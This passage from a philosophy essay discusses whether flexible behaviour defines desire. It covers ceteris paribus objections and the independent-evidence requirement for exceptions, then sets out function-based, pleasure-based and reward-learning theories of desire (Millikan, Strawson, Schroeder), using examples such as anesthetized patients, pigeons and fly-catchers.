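The most serious objection to adding exceptions is that they may protect the criterion from any evidence against it. Whenever someone describes a rigid desire, a defender of the criterion can say that something must have interfered.

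Philosophers of science know this problem from laws that hold "ceteris paribus", or other things being equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* includes an example very close to the flexibility criterion: people who want something, and believe that a certain act is the best way to get it, will attempt that act. Such laws are false unless they have an escape clause, which seems to make them empty. Earman and Roberts (1999) see little hope of solving the problem by listing every interfering factor. Their example is the law that prices rise when demand increases and supply stays the same.

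Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey reply that anyone who uses a clause of this kind promises to explain each exception by some factor for which there is independent evidence. In the patient's case, the drug is on the anesthetist's chart, and the anesthetist can confirm that it is working by stimulating a nerve and seeing that the muscle doesn't twitch. None of this evidence depends on assuming that the patient wants anything. But if the only sign that the person turning the wrong key has a mental block is that they keep turning it, the block doesn't meet this requirement.

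The pigeons are an intermediate case. A defender can say that the light's association with food draws their pecks and interferes with their desire to eat. Pigeons also peck at such a light when pecking has no effect on whether they get food, which is independent evidence for this explanation.

Independent evidence isn't enough. Earman and Roberts consider the absurd law that, other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. A rubber ball doesn't, but its molecular structure explains why, and there is plenty of independent evidence for that structure. The law therefore passes the test. One could defend in the same way the claim that, other things being equal, people whistle when they want tea. Whenever someone wants tea and doesn't whistle, there is some reason for it, and we could probably discover it.

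The flaw in the claim about whistling is that wanting tea has nothing to do with whistling. If we removed whatever was keeping people silent, those who wanted tea would whistle no more than those who didn't. So a defender of the flexibility criterion should also accept the condition that, when the interference is removed, flexibility appears in agents that have the desire and not in otherwise similar agents that lack it. For example, as the muscle relaxant wears off, a patient who wants the surgeon to stop will try to speak, then groan or move a hand, while a patient who is content for the surgeon to continue won't.

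With this condition, the defeasible version can fail. A rat that eagerly took cocaine but kept pressing a disabled lever instead of a working one would count against it, if researchers had already removed everything they suspected of interfering. Defenders could always reply that the cause hadn't been found yet, but repeated failures to find one would make the criterion less and less believable, which is how most scientific generalizations lose support.

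A generalization also isn't empty just because its exceptions can't be fully listed. Schwitzgebel points out that rivers wear away the outside bank at a bend unless the river is frozen, the bank is too hard or someone has installed a powerful fan to keep the water off it. Nobody could finish this list, but the generalization is still informative, and a geographer could easily find out if it were false.

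The cluster version is harder to refute. No particular mark is necessary, so one inflexible desire can't count against it, and its defenders can adjust how much each mark matters. It would become less useful if the marks stopped occurring together, for instance if the animals that worked hardest for a food were no more likely than others to eat it. The evidential version can be tested in a similar way, because flexibility would be a poor sign of desire if it rarely accompanied the other signs.

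### Theories that place desire elsewhere

Anyone who accepts only the evidential version has to say what desire is, if it isn't a disposition to act flexibly. Three theories differ on this.

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau's theory identifies a desire by its function of producing certain actions. It easily accounts for the paralyzed patient, whose desire keeps its function even when the drug prevents it from working. But the theory needs a way to exclude the snapper, whose tongue flicks at any small dark shape. The nerves that control its tongue presumably also have the function of producing an action that gets it flies. Requiring a desire to work together with beliefs would exclude the snapper, but it would also reintroduce some of the flexibility that the theory seemed not to require.

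The function of an animal's behavior can also differ from the goal the behavior suggests. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light can show that they are keeping the light around them constant, but the benefit probably comes from something that varies with the light, such as the risk from predators. We need not suppose that plankton have desires. But if an animal with desires were like this, a test of flexibility would suggest that it wanted a certain level of light, while a theory based on function might imply that it wanted to avoid predators.

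For Galen Strawson, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it doesn't. On this view, the person who can only twist the radio's knob clearly has a desire. The fly-catcher has one if it enjoys getting flies and minds going without, however few ways it has of catching them, but it would be hard to find out whether it feels either. Addicts who crave a drug without enjoying it are a problem for this theory, because they may feel only the displeasure. Critics also object that pleasure is normally a result of getting what one wants. If so, the desire must exist before the pleasure and can't consist in it.

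Timothy Schroeder argues that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the actions, feelings and some of the patterns of attention that people associate with desire, and that the system's output is a signal that drives learning. On this theory, an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. A pigeon that loses food by pecking at a light could therefore want food even if all its behavior were rigid. It may have learned to peck at the light because food is a reward for it, in which case the pecking is a product of its desire for food.

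The theory also divides fly-catchers in a new way, by whether they learn from catching flies rather than by how many ways they can catch them. A fly-catcher whose tongue movements are entirely built in, and which never learns from catching a fly, has no desire for flies. Another with the same single movement could want flies if it learns from its catches which twigs are worth watching.

Schroeder's theory implies that a creature could have desires even if it couldn't move or feel. It could want sunny days without enjoying them, minding their absence or being inclined to do anything about the weather. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. The theory's defenders can reply that desire is a natural kind, so scientists have to discover what it is, as they discovered that water is H₂O. In that case, people's intuitions about imaginary fly-catchers and weather watchers are weak evidence about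 what desire is.

Schwitzgebel's account and Schroeder's definition disagree about aliens who behave, feel and think as people do when they want things, but who lack reward-based learning. Schwitzgebel would say that they had desires, whatever mechanism produced their behavior, feelings and thoughts. By Schroeder's definition, they would have none, however many ways they had of getting what they seemed to want.
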